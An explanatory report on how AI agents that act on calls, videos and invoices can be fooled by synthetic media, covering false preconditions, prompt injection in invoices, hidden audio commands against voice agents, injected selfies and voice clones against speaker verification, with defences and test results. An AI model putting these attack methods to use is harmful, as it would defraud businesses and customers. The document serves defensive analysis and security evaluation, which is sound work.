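# AI agents acting on calls, videos and documents that may be synthetic

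## From a call, a video or a document to an action

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending a payment or changing a record, rather than only answering questions. Each tool is an ordinary program that the model can run by filling in a few values, such as the amount and account number for a payment. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on such systems, describes the usual design as a loop of observing, reasoning and acting, often with a memory that carries over between rounds.

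Much of what agents now observe is speech, pictures and paperwork. Any of it may be synthetic media, meaning audio, images, video or documents that software has generated or altered to pass for genuine. A voice clone, for example, is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. Banks and accounts departments have long dealt with forgery, but when an agent is in charge, a forgery may lead to a payment without any human looking at it.

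### Where agents already act on such evidence

In July 2026 the bank SEB opened an AI phone line in Lithuania for nights, weekends and holidays. According to Lrytas' *Viename bankų* (2026), a newspaper report of the bank's announcement, the line blocks a customer's payment card or online-bank access after a conversation in ordinary speech, and on its first night no caller asked for further help from a human. Blocking access is a cautious first task to hand over, because a fraudulent call could inconvenience a customer by locking them out but would not move any money. SEB plans to add functions and to bring the line to Latvia and Estonia.

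Some tools called agents do not act in this way. *Bank of America adds AI to EricaAssist for faster calls* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that more than 18,000 of the bank's customer service staff use a tool that summarises why a client is calling and suggests what to do next. The article calls it a "human-assisted AI agent", but the employee decides whether to follow the suggestion.

Internal help desks have gone further. In October 2026, Zendesk, which makes customer-service software, launched agents that work out what an employee is requesting, such as an access approval or a building badge, and start a workflow an administrator has already built. *Zendesk launches AI agents for employee service tasks* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 300 customers ran these workflows 6 million times in the first five weeks. In freight, Loadsmart (2026) announced agents that carry out shipping work from end to end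 inside the systems large shippers already use.

For *Aegis*, Li, Chen and Wei (2026) built simulated voice agents for a bank, an IT help desk and a freight dispatcher in order to attack them. The services they modelled give a fair idea of what a deceived agent could do in such a job. The bank agent reads out balances and transfers funds. The help-desk agent resets passwords, recovers accounts and grants access rights. The dispatcher changes delivery addresses and creates new loads. In all three settings, the agent authenticates the caller before moving on to the service.

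Invoice payments are the closest match to the case used throughout the following pages. Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026) describes a pilot, announced in October 2026 by Visa and two billing firms, BILL and Billtrust, in which BILL's agent starts and completes a business customer's invoice payments "without the need for human authentication". The agent holds a digital stand-in for the customer's payment details, along with instructions on what to pay and how. It pays only approved invoices, according to Bramwell's *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (2026). The human decision is therefore made at approval, and if a forged invoice is approved, no second person checks it before the agent pays.

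Insurers that settle claims from photographs of damage have the same problem, and so do firms that open accounts from a selfie and a picture of a passport.

### The path from signal to action

Suppose a company has an agent that handles its payments. A caller who sounds like one of the company's suppliers asks the agent to send a $50,000 payment to a new bank account.

The path begins with capture, when a microphone turns sound, or a camera turns light, into a stream of numbers. A microphone records whatever sound reaches it, so a loudspeaker playing a voice clone produces as valid a recording as a person speaking. A caller can also skip the microphone and feed computer-generated sound straight into the line.

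The data then travels through a phone network, a video service or an email system, and the agent receives only what comes out at the other end. Phone networks compress speech and remove part of its frequency range. As a result, an honest supplier on a bad line may sound odd, and the call may lose some of the fine detail that could reveal a cloned voice.

The model then turns sound into words, or a scanned page into a name, an amount and an account number. This step can fail even without an attacker, since one misread digit can send money to a stranger.

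The system forms a belief from the reading, which here means only the statement about the world that it carries forward and acts on. Suppose the model has heard a caller say that the supplier's account has changed. If the system carries forward "the supplier's account has changed", it no longer records that the statement came from a caller, which was the reason to doubt it. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) locates the danger at this point. It argues that when the surrounding software accepts the model's free text as fact, the software "collapses observation, interpretation, instruction, and permission into one string."

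The last step is the tool call, which sends the payment program an amount and an account number. Unless somebody has designed the system otherwise, nothing in those values shows whether the account number came from the company's supplier file or from a voice on the phone.

Only some of the facts along this path are worth checking. Zhang and colleagues call a fact action-critical if flipping it would change whether the right decision is to allow, ask or block, with the user's instructions and the tool's rules held fixed. The caller's mood is not action-critical, but the new account's ownership is, because if the account does not belong to the supplier, the right decision changes from allowing the payment to blocking it.

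The longer an action can wait, the more checking is possible. Hatami and colleagues give the example of a protection relay in a power grid, which works on a cycle of 4 milliseconds. One method of authenticating a recording, which looks for the faint trace of the mains frequency, needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal, so it is too slow for the relay. A payment agent has more time, since a supplier can usually wait an hour for $50,000. A caller's insistence that the payment can't wait doesn't make it more urgent for the company.

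### Is it genuine, is it true, and may this person ask?

A spoof detector is a model that judges whether speech is live and human or synthetic, replayed or altered. Even a perfect one would not be enough for the payment agent to decide whether to pay. That decision depends on three separate questions: whether the recording is genuine, whether what the person says is true, and whether the person is entitled to ask for the payment.

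Genuine audio can still convey a false claim. For example, a supplier's former bookkeeper might phone in her own voice and say that the firm has changed banks. A detector would correctly classify her voice as real, but the firm has not changed banks, and she lost the right to speak for it when she left. A current bookkeeper could also make a false claim in good faith, by reading out an account number that she copied from a forged email.

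A true statement, like a genuine voice, is not enough to show that an agent should act on a request. For example, a stranger phones an IT help desk using a clone of an employee's voice and reports that the employee is locked out of her account. She really is locked out, because she mistyped her password that morning. The agent can confirm this from its own records, but the voice is still fake and the stranger has no right to a new password.

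Callers who are entitled to make a request but use a synthetic voice to make it used to be rare, and they are becoming common. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) describes a service that uses temporary phone numbers to call businesses for its paying subscribers, wait on hold and negotiate their bills. The service's terms make the subscriber legally responsible for the call. A customer is entitled to negotiate her own bill through such a bot, even though the voice is synthetic. If the bot cites a cheaper offer that a competitor never made, the content is false too. A spoof detector would be right to flag the call, but a company that hung up on every flagged call would cut off customers with legitimate requests.

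An AI agent may also be entitled to take one action but not another. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that large American banks let outside agents see customer accounts but not move money on their own. Four of the biggest banks now turn away customers who hand a login to an AI agent. Even if the login is real and the customer shared it willingly, that does not settle what the agent may do with it.

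So the agent has to check different sources for different questions. Evidence about the recording comes from the signal or from its provenance, the record of where a piece of evidence came from and what happened to it on the way. The supplier and its bank can confirm the correct account number. Who may change that number depends on what the two companies have agreed, which listening to the call won't reveal. Hatami and colleagues reach a related conclusion from a study of a power grid, where noise, time limits and the consequences of false alarms made detectors unfit to decide on their own. Better detectors might ease those practical limits, but they still couldn't show that a caller with a real voice is entitled to make the request.

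### Instructions and false preconditions

False input can cause harm by giving the agent instructions. Prompt injection is text, sound or imagery from an untrusted source that a model takes for an instruction. For example, an invoice might contain an instruction for the software that processes it to send the company's supplier list to an outside address. The attack works only if the model follows that instruction, which the agent's owner never gave.

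An attacker can also cause harm without giving the agent any instructions, by getting it to accept a false precondition. A false precondition is an untrue claim that makes a harmful action look permitted. For example, suppose an agent's owner has told it to pay known suppliers, and it receives an invoice with a known supplier's name and logo but a criminal's account number. The agent then pays the criminal.

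Filters for prompt injection look for commands in material that should contain only data, and the second invoice contains no command. Zhang and colleagues, who distinguish these two paths, point out that most defences against prompt injection target the instruction path and that attacks through false preconditions bypass instruction classifiers entirely. A filter cannot identify the fraud from the wording either, because honest suppliers also write "Our bank details have changed" when they change banks. A filter strict enough to block the thief's message would also block theirs.

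The phone caller does ask the agent for something. But the agent's job is to take requests from callers, so a filter that removed them would leave it with no work. The request is harmful only because the account belongs to somebody else, which doesn't depend on how the request is phrased.

A false precondition can also arise without an attacker, when a model misreads a blurred scan or fills a gap with a plausible guess. Zhang and colleagues audited 500 tasks and counted the unsupported claims on which an action depended, whatever their origin. Every one of those claims led to an unsafe action when no defence was in place, and 49.6% still did when the model's prompt included safety instructions. The second figure is only indirect evidence about trained filters, because it comes from a warning in a prompt, but it does show the weakness of relying on a model to check its own beliefs. Zhang and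 colleagues instead propose evidence-carrying agents, which take the decision away from the model.

### The odds that the request is genuine

Real checks make mistakes, so whoever sets the agent's rules needs to know how far a passed check should shift the estimate. They can calculate this with Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds.

The $50,000 request counts as genuine if the supplier, through someone entitled to speak for it, wants the money in that account, and as fake otherwise. A genuine request could therefore arrive in a synthetic voice. If one in five requests like this is fake, the odds that this one is genuine are 4 to 1. The one-in-five figure is made up for the arithmetic and is not an estimate of real fraud. It describes only calls in which the voice sounds like the supplier's, so the agent may not count the familiar voice again as evidence that the request is genuine.

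Now the agent runs a check that always confirms genuine requests and wrongly confirms 5% of fakes. The likelihood ratio of a confirmation is how many times more probable it is if the request is genuine than if it is fake: 100% divided by 5%, or 20. In odds form, Bayes' rule reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The confirmation raises the odds that the request is genuine from 4:1 to 80:1. The rule for updating the odds follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability that a confirmed request is genuine equals the share of all requests that are both genuine and confirmed, divided by the share that are confirmed. The probability that it is fake equals the share that are both fake and confirmed, divided by the same number, which cancels when we divide the first probability by the second.

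Counting cases gives the same result. Of 1,000 such requests, 800 are genuine and 200 are fake. The check confirms all the genuine requests and 10 of the fakes, so about 1.2% of confirmed requests (10 of 810) are fake.

The chance that a confirmed request is fake depends on both the check's 5% error rate and how common fakes were to begin with. If criminals have singled out the company and four in five such requests are fake, the odds that a request is genuine start at 1 to 4. The same confirmation raises them only to 5 to 1, so one confirmed request in six is a fraud.

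The likelihood ratio can also change, because it depends on the forgers as much as on the check. If forgers improve until half of their fakes pass, the ratio falls from 20 to 2, and a pass raises the original odds of 4 to 1 only to 8 to 1. If fakes pass as often as genuine requests do, the ratio is 1 and the result gives the agent no evidence either way.

The example also assumes, for simplicity, that the check never turns away an honest caller. If it confirmed only 90% of genuine requests, a confirmation would be slightly weaker evidence, with a ratio of 18. The meaning of a failed check would change more. Among the 1,000 requests, 80 genuine ones would now fail alongside 190 fakes, so about three in ten failed requests would be genuine.

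## Synthetic streams and hidden commands fed to the agent

A bank that opens accounts online may ask an applicant for a selfie and a picture of a passport. In a presentation attack, a fraudster puts something fake in front of a real camera or microphone, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a video playing on another screen. In an injection attack, the fraudster replaces the data that the camera or microphone should have supplied. This differs from prompt injection because an injected selfie contains no instruction. It works by making a precondition falsely appear to be met, in this case that the right person is in front of the camera.

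### Why presentation tests miss injected fakes

A face-recognition system captures an image, extracts measurements from it, compares them with a stored reference and decides whether the two match. ISO/IEC 30107, the international standard on presentation attacks, describes nine points where an attacker could interfere. The attacker could show a fake to the camera, swap the image after capture, or tamper with the software that extracts the measurements, the measurements, the software that compares them, the stored references, a reference on its way out of storage, the matching score or the final decision.

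The ISO/IEC 30107 tests cover only fakes shown to the camera. The European specification *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024) covers images swapped in after the camera. Kévin Carta, who edited that specification and directs CLR Labs, a laboratory that evaluates detection products, explains in his slides *Injection attack* (2025) why fraudsters would want to make the swap. According to the slides, the best detectors now easily spot a screen held up to a camera. An injected video loses little or no quality on the way in and gives the detector no screen to spot. A product could therefore catch every mask and tablet in the ISO/IEC tests and still accept an injected face.

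Remote checks are especially exposed because the camera belongs to the applicant. A bank can supervise the camera in its branch but has much less control over what an applicant has installed on a laptop at home.

### How the fake gets in and what it shows

CEN/TS 18099 separates the method of an injection attack, which is how the fake gets in, from the instrument, which is the fake itself. The same virtual camera can deliver a stolen recording or a live face swap, so a defence against one instrument may not stop another.

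| Part of the attack | What it does | Main defence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual camera | Poses as a real camera | Look for virtual cameras on the device | Hardware can also imitate a camera |
| Emulator | Imitates a whole phone on a computer | Check that the app is running on a real phone | The emulator may hide the signs |
| Intercepted function call | Changes what the app receives when it asks for a picture | Look for tampering with the phone, and protect the app's code | The attacker controls the phone |
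| Altered transmission | Changes the picture on its way to the server | Encrypt and sign the data | A picture may be false before the app signs it |
| Replay | Reuses a genuine recording | Ask for an unpredictable movement | Live fakes can respond |
| Face swap | Puts the victim's face on the attacker | Look for visual defects, or ask for a hand in front of the face | Better software leaves fewer defects |
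| Fully synthetic face | Hides who the attacker is | Look for signs of generation, and compare the face with an identity document | The document may be forged too |

The strength of a random challenge can depend heavily on the attack instrument, such as a prepared video. If an app asks for five different movements in a random order, there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, so a fraudster with one prepared video has a 0.8% chance of having the right one. If the app allows 100 attempts and picks a new order each time, the chance of at least one success rises to about 57%, so the app also needs to limit attempts. CEN/TS 18099 gives more than a hundred possible orders as an example of enough variety, and includes attempt counters among its defences.

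None of this is very effective against a live face swap. The fraudster turns his own head when prompted, and the software redraws his face as the victim's. CEN/TS 18099 recommends artefact detectors, which look for visible or audible traces of synthesis, because live fakes usually have more defects than fakes somebody has had weeks to clean up. It also recommends defending against both methods and instruments, so that a fraudster needs both a way in and a convincing fake.

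### How a laboratory tests a product

An evaluation under CEN/TS 18099 starts from the security target, a document that lists the threats the product should resist and the features meant to stop them. The evaluator checks that the list is complete and then attacks the product. In the first phase, the evaluator looks for an attack that succeeds once. CEN/TS 18099 calls this identification, and the draft of its international successor calls it discovery. In the second phase, exploitation, the evaluator has to make the attack work again.

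ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of that successor, sets out the scoring in detail. During discovery, the laboratory may have advantages a criminal would lack, such as the product's source code. During exploitation, it has to reproduce the attack under operational conditions, using only the knowledge and tools it gained during discovery. The evaluator gives each phase points for difficulty and adds them up. An attack with fewer than 10 points gets no rating. Higher scores are rated basic (10–19), enhanced basic (20–29), moderate or substantial (30–39) and high (40 and above).

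In a made-up example, an expert needs 40 working days to develop an attack on a phone app and 10 to repeat it. Then somebody releases a ready-made tool. Although the app hasn't changed, a merely competent attacker can now develop the attack in five days and repeat it in less than one.

| Criterion | Discovery, before | Exploitation, before | Discovery, after | Exploitation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
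| Time | 10 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Expertise | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Inside knowledge of the product | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Equipment | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Access to the product | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Access to the victim's face or voice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervision of the session | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 20 | 11 | 13 |

The attack scores 41 points before the tool appears and 24 afterwards, so it drops from high to enhanced basic.

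That drop matters because a product fails if the evaluator finds a repeatable attack rated at or below the level of the evaluation. The app would therefore pass a Substantial-level evaluation before the tool appeared, with the vulnerability recorded as a residual risk, but fail one afterwards. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a post sponsored by the testing laboratory iBeta, presents the falling scores as a way of keeping the method up to date. They do this for new evaluations, but they don't change a certificate issued the previous year.

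The draft has three levels of evaluation. At the Basic level, developers may assess their own products. The Substantial level requires at least 10 kinds of fake, two delivery methods and 25 working days. The High level requires at least 15 kinds of fake, three delivery methods and 30 days.

Products also have to let honest people through. The draft requires at least 300 genuine attempts and recommends that the product wrongly reject no more than 15% of them. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because a product that wrongly rejects 1% of people would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors in 300 independent attempts.

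The draft defines no matching error rate for attacks, because the evaluator is looking for one attack that works repeatedly. A certificate therefore gives a rough idea of how much effort a successful fake would take, but not of how often fakes pass, which makes it hard to use in Bayes' rule. Counting blocked attempts in the laboratory would not show how often fakes pass in practice either, since criminals who find one attack that works will keep using it.

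### A provisional specification and an unfinished standard

The international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, is still a working draft, according to ISO's catalogue. Work began in January 2025, according to Carta, and the comment period on the first draft ran until June of that year. In July 2026, Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* described experts discussing a minimum list of attack methods for laboratories to cover. Publication is planned for 2027, according to the iBeta post.

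CEN/TS 18099 is provisional too. CEN approved it for an initial three years and planned to ask its members after two years whether it could become a full European Standard. In 2025, Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet onboarding can't wait for biometrics security standards completion* reported agencies' complaints that the specification lacked the technical detail needed to validate a product.

Companies can't wait for the final version, however. Singal (2026) reports in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* that firms issuing legally recognised electronic signatures and certificates in the European Union face an end-of-2026 deadline for biometric testing that includes injection attacks.

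### Growth figures and perfect scores

Most figures on the growth of injection attacks come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Carta's slides quote a 783% rise in 2024 from iProov, which sells a defence against these attacks, and a 200% rise in 2023 from the research firm Gartner. A 783% rise means almost nine times as many attacks, but the slides don't give the starting number. Vendors can count only the attacks they notice, so better detection or more customers would also raise the total. Biometric Update has forecast more than 4 billion attacks by 2028, in a market report and buyers' guide it produced with a consultancy. None of these figures gives a company the prior odds of an attack, which it would need to apply Bayes' rule.

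Laboratory tests are better evidence, and the published results are very good. ID Tech Wire (2026) reports that the laboratory BixeLab made 600 injection attempts against a product from Aware, using 10 kinds of fake and four delivery methods. None succeeded, and the product rejected no genuine users. Biometric Update's *BixeLab test shows Oz Forensics’ biometric IAD protects against deepfake fraud* reports that the Oz Forensics product also accepted no fakes and rejected no genuine users on the web, Android and iPhones. Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reports that BixeLab also failed to bypass a product from Idemia.

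These outside tests are a poor guide to how the average product would do, because under the ISO/IEC draft the laboratory gives its report to the developer, who decides whether to publish it. If most products failed and their developers didn't publish the reports, the public record could look much as it does now.

The field is also small, and few people have the necessary expertise. CLR Labs, whose director edits the rules, carried out the evaluation under those rules reported in Biometric Update's *Unissey levels-up biometric injection attack detection certification*. The result may still be correct, but studies by researchers with no stake in the market would be stronger evidence.

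Certificates can also be narrow. Persona (2026) announced a High-level certificate based on an evaluation of its Android software kit, which other firms build into their apps. An attacker using a web page would encounter different software. Zorz (2026), in *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, argues more generally that certification covers a particular version and configuration and doesn't establish that a product is secure today.

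The most informative result may come from iProov (2026), which reports that the laboratory Ingenium spent 40 days testing iProov's product under requirements stricter than CEN's highest level. iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* puts the rate of false rejections at 1.3%. The testers never got an injection method to work, so they never tried their synthetic faces and deepfake videos. The ISO/IEC draft also allows an evaluator to skip the fakes if no injection method works in the time available. Ingenium's result is good evidence that the product blocked the injection methods it tried, but no evidence that the product would recognise a deepfake that arrived by another route.

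### Agents with no trusted sensor

Many agents can't keep out synthetic media by blocking the route it takes to reach them. A payment agent that accepts uploaded invoices receives forged and genuine files in the same way. An agent in a video meeting receives whatever each participant's computer sends, and it usually can't inspect those computers. Finding a virtual camera would prove little anyway, because people also use them for ordinary purposes such as changing their background. On a phone call, the sound comes from equipment that the agent's owner has never seen.

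Identity-checking apps have a similar problem. According to CEN/TS 18099, an app cannot be sure that the data it receives came from the trusted camera, so the specification relies on cryptography. Cameras could sign their pictures at the moment of capture, but the experts in Biometric Update's report doubt that this will become compulsory soon. Encrypting a supplier's call would stop strangers from altering it on the way, but the caller could still feed a voice clone into the line.

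Some defences against the fake itself do carry over. The payment agent could ask the caller to repeat an unexpected phrase, which would make an old recording useless. A correct response would show that the speech was live but not who or what produced it, because voice-cloning software can repeat a phrase live as easily as face-swapping software can follow a request to turn the head. The agent can also limit the number of attempts.

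The company can use device and session checks only if it moves the request to a system it controls. In a supplier portal, for instance, it could tie an uploaded invoice to a login and look for signs of tampering with the app. The $50,000 caller has provided no such evidence, so from the call alone the agent knows only what the voice asked for and how it sounded.

The rating scheme also suggests that an agent working alone is an easier target. In the ISO/IEC draft, a trained operator who watches remotely adds five points to the difficulty of an attack, two in discovery and three in exploitation. An unsupervised session adds none, and neither does a system that allows unlimited attempts. An agent that answers every call at any hour may have both weaknesses. A fraudster who has found a working injection route can also reuse it.

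iBeta's testers give a product credit if any part of the system stops the attack, even if the dedicated injection detector misses it. By the same standard, a payment agent could be fooled by the voice and still be safe if a later step blocks payment to the new account.

### Commands hidden in ordinary sound

An attacker doesn't have to impersonate anybody if an agent will follow commands in background audio. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks in which somebody nearby plays a disguised command while a genuine user is talking to an agent. Speaker verification, which compares a voice with an enrolled recording, might well pass such a session because the main voice is the user's.

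The researchers wrote and selected 200 pairs of instructions, each with a harmless request and a malicious one, across eight settings such as home control and personal finance. They disguised the malicious commands in ten ways. Some were too high-pitched for people to hear, some sounded like noise, and others were audible but hard to follow, such as those in a foreign language. The benchmark has 2,160 attack recordings. The team tested 11 models with simulated tools, so an obeyed command was recorded as a tool call but did no damage. Another AI model helped judge which instruction the agent had followed, which adds some uncertainty to the scores.

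On average, the attacks succeeded 49% of the time. The disguise made a large difference, with one type of inaudible command working in 82% of trials and whispered commands in only 6%. Average success by model ranged from 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 69% for a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study, so these figures may not describe the agents that companies use now.

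Flash-Lite's low score is not a strong reason to choose it, because even with no attack it carried out only 42% of users' requests, against 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Liu and colleagues suggest that models with better hearing also pick up hidden commands better. That seems plausible, but Qwen3-Omni-Flash is an exception in their results. It handled ordinary requests about as well as Gemini 3 Pro, at 93.5%, yet attacks against it succeeded only 45% of the time, which suggests that a model can hear well without following hidden commands so often.

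The attacks also reduced the share of users' own requests that agents completed, from 76% in normal conditions to 25%. A user might therefore notice that something had gone wrong, though perhaps only after the agent had acted.

Physical tests gave more mixed results. With the loudspeaker half a metre from the device, average success fell from 69% when it faced the microphone to 28% when it was at a right angle. Foreign-language commands played from two to five metres away worked in 10 of 12 combinations of model and distance. The team also tried the attacks on a commercial phone with a built-in assistant, in front of 20 volunteers from its own laboratory. Inaudible commands succeeded about 60% of the time, and few volunteers noticed them. When the commands were in dialect, volunteers sometimes heard a voice but didn't understand it. Twenty colleagues are too few to show how the public would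 react, but the trial shows that the attack can work outside a simulation.

### Defences that listen for a second voice

Liu and colleagues first tried two defences that add warnings or restrictions to the model's prompt. On the one model they used to compare defences, both helped somewhat, but their own system, which checks the audio before the agent receives it, did better. The system splits the recording into separate tracks, checks whether the quieter track seems to come from a different speaker, and transcribes that track to see whether it contains meaningful speech. It blocks the input only if all three stages suggest an attack.

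This defence cut the average success rate across the ten disguises from 49% to about 14%. It cut the success rate of one kind of inaudible command from 71% to 2%, but another kind still succeeded 34% of the time and foreign-language commands 29%.

The defence's false alarm rate depended heavily on background noise. It flagged at most 1.5% of harmless requests against the noise of a station, traffic, a bus or a park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a small meeting room with several people talking. The meeting-room rate is more than twice the maximum that the ISO/IEC draft recommends for identity checks, though identity checks do a different job from this defence.

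An alarm is therefore stronger evidence of an attack in some places than in others. Suppose the defence catches 80% of attacks everywhere. On a bus, where it flags 1% of harmless requests, an alarm is 80 times as likely during an attack as during a harmless request. In the meeting room, it is only about 2.3 times as likely. An agent that takes instructions in meetings would have to ask people to confirm so often that they might start agreeing without listening.

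The defence also assumes that the main speaker is the rightful user and that the attacker sounds different. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a replay or a good clone of the user's voice could make the defence less reliable. It would not protect against the $50,000 caller, whose voice is the only one on the line.

### Commands in pictures

Liu and colleagues also cite earlier attacks that hid commands in images and web pages. They consider sound more exposed because a microphone picks up whatever is nearby, while a picture normally has to be uploaded. That distinction is fair for a phone assistant but much less so for an agent that processes invoices, because strangers regularly send it pictures.

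The success rates for sound can't be applied to images, and neither can the best tested defence, which separates the audio tracks. Separation works because the command and the request come from different speakers. On an invoice, a hidden instruction and the amount due are on the same page from the same sender, so they can't be separated by source.

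## Cloned voices against automated phone lines

Some banks let customers prove who they are by speaking. In 2023, journalists used voice clones to pass these checks and get into bank accounts. Cloning has since improved, and an AI agent may now take the call. A fraudster can therefore try to fool the software that checks the voice or persuade the agent.

### From a voice to a yes or no

*A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) describes how a modern speaker verification system works. Developers train a model on many voices so that it learns which features tell people apart. A customer then enrols by recording a few samples, which the model turns into a list of numbers called a voice profile. When somebody phones and claims to be that customer, the model turns the new speech into a second list and compares it with the profile.

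A common way to compare them is cosine similarity. The system multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds up the products. It then divides the total by the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squares:

similarity = sum of products ÷ (length of profile × length of new list)

Real profiles have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the enrolled profile is (3, 4) and the new call gives (4, 3), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each profile has a vector length of 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. A caller whose speech gives (4, −3) scores 0.

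Nobody sounds exactly the same twice, so the bank has to choose a threshold, the lowest score that counts as a match. Raising the threshold lets in fewer strangers (false acceptances) but turns away more customers (false rejections). NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which the US standards institute wrote for federal agencies, explain that designers usually put security first, because a rejected customer can try again or use another method.

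The guidelines require the biometric systems they permit to have a false acceptance rate of at most 1 in 10,000, and recommend a false rejection rate below 5%. At exactly those rates, a system would wrongly reject 500 of 10,000 calls from customers and wrongly accept one of 10,000 calls from strangers. A match would be very strong evidence that the caller is the customer, because the customer would be 9,500 times as likely to match as a stranger (95% divided by 0.01%).

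### Why a low error rate doesn't cover clones

That calculation applies only to strangers who make no effort to sound like the customer. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open-source systems, using 20 minutes of real speech from each person. They set the verifier's threshold so that only 0.01% of ordinary impostors would pass. Clones from the three systems passed 43%, 56% and 83% of the time.

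If such a verifier accepts 95% of real customers, a real customer is only 1.1 to 2.2 times as likely to match as one of these clones, so a bank that knew it was facing cloners would learn very little from a match.

Raising the threshold wouldn't help much. According to Hong and colleagues, two genuine recordings of the same person typically have a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8. The clones averaged between 0.56 and 0.68, so a threshold high enough to block most of them would also reject many customers.

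The paper's abstract describes the verifier as commercial, but it was a research model that the team trained, so the percentages don't describe any particular bank's line. Twenty minutes of speech is also more than a criminal could find for many people. Some newer cloning systems need only a few seconds, though Hong and colleagues didn't test how well clones made from so little speech would match.

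### Adding a spoof detector

A bank can add a spoof detector, which looks for traces of synthesis rather than checking whose voice it is. Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where it accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech. Hong and colleagues trained a detector on clones from three systems, and its equal error rate on clones from those same systems was 0.83%.

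The detector's error rate rose from 0.83% to 24.84% on 326 recordings, about half of them fakes from eight other speech generators. Genuine speech is about 120 times as likely as a fake to pass at the first rate, but only about three times as likely at the second. This test was small, but a thirtyfold rise in errors is too large to be due to chance. Changing the language raised the error rate much less, to 3.5% and 4.6% on two collections of English recordings.

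The largest public test of such systems is ASVspoof, a series of competitions that began in 2015. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the latest edition, which 53 teams entered. Almost 2,000 speakers made the recordings on their own equipment, and the final test contains 16 kinds of attack that weren't in the teams' training data. In seven of these, the organisers altered the fake to mislead a detector, a verifier or both.

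One track of the competition tests detectors alone. The other tests complete systems, which should accept the right person's genuine speech and reject everything else. The organisers rank the complete systems by a cost:

cost = 1.58 × share of rightful speakers rejected + 0.16 × share of other people accepted + 0.84 × share of fakes accepted

A system that accepted everyone would have a cost of 1. The best entry restricted to the competition's own data had a cost of 0.28. When teams could also use large speech models pretrained on other recordings, the best cost fell to 0.07. A system would reach 0.07 if, for example, it rejected 2% of rightful speakers and accepted 3% of other people and 4% of fakes.

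Later work has come close to that result with simpler systems. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports a cost of 0.092, which would have placed second. However, the system's developers trained it with all seven compression methods they identified in the final test, whereas a bank doesn't know in advance how its callers' networks will alter their speech.

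### Good scores that don't travel

A bank would also have trouble reproducing these results because the organisers use the correct answers to find the best possible threshold for calculating each cost, while a bank has to choose its threshold beforehand. It can choose sensibly if the detector reports the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, because the right threshold then follows from how common fakes are and how much each kind of mistake costs.

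For the detector track, the organisers' assumptions give a threshold of −0.64. The detector that did best with an ideal threshold produced scores between 0 and 1, all above −0.64, so at the preset threshold it would have accepted every fake. A bank that looked only at the headline ranking might have missed this fault, which Wang and colleagues largely fixed with a one-line formula that turns probabilities into log ratios.

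Detectors make more errors on unfamiliar recordings. Four of the top five teams in the detector track tested their systems on older ASVspoof collections and on clips of celebrities and politicians from the internet. Equal error rates were 3% to 4% on ASVspoof 5 and, with one exception, above 10% elsewhere, reaching 27% in the worst case. The systems also had error rates of 10% to 12% on recordings from 2015, so newer fakes can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues conclude that current detectors are fitted too closely to particular datasets.

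Complete systems have the same weakness. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) describes a system with equal error rates of 2.25% for its verifier and 0.16% for its spoof detector. The system's combined cost was 0.0375 on the collection that supplied its training data and 0.40, more than ten times as high, on ASVspoof 5.

Even ASVspoof 5 covers a narrower range of speech than a bank's phone calls. It consists of people reading audiobooks in English, whereas callers hesitate, interrupt and speak many languages. The entries also date from 2024, and speech generators have improved since.

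### Combining the two scores

Suppose a verifier and a spoof detector each give a score from 0 to 1, and the phone line admits any caller whose scores average at least 0.5. A good clone scores 0.95 for matching the customer's voice and 0.20 for sounding like live human speech. The average is 0.575, so the clone gets in. The high match score offsets the low score for live speech, even though a good clone should match the customer's voice closely.

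Some ASVspoof teams used weighted averages, but others prevented one score from compensating for the other. One team took the lower of the two scores, which would be 0.20 here. Another raised the detector's score to the power of 1,000 before multiplying it by the verifier's. That turns 0.999 into 0.37 and 0.99 into about 0.00004, so a caller has a chance of being accepted only if the detector's score is very close to 1.

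Bayes' rule also gives the weaker check more influence. A wrong caller is either another person speaking normally or somebody using a clone. Let V be the likelihood ratio of the evidence for the customer against another person, and S the ratio for the customer against a clone. If a share f of wrong callers use clones, then:

1 ÷ combined ratio = (1 − f) ÷ V + f ÷ S

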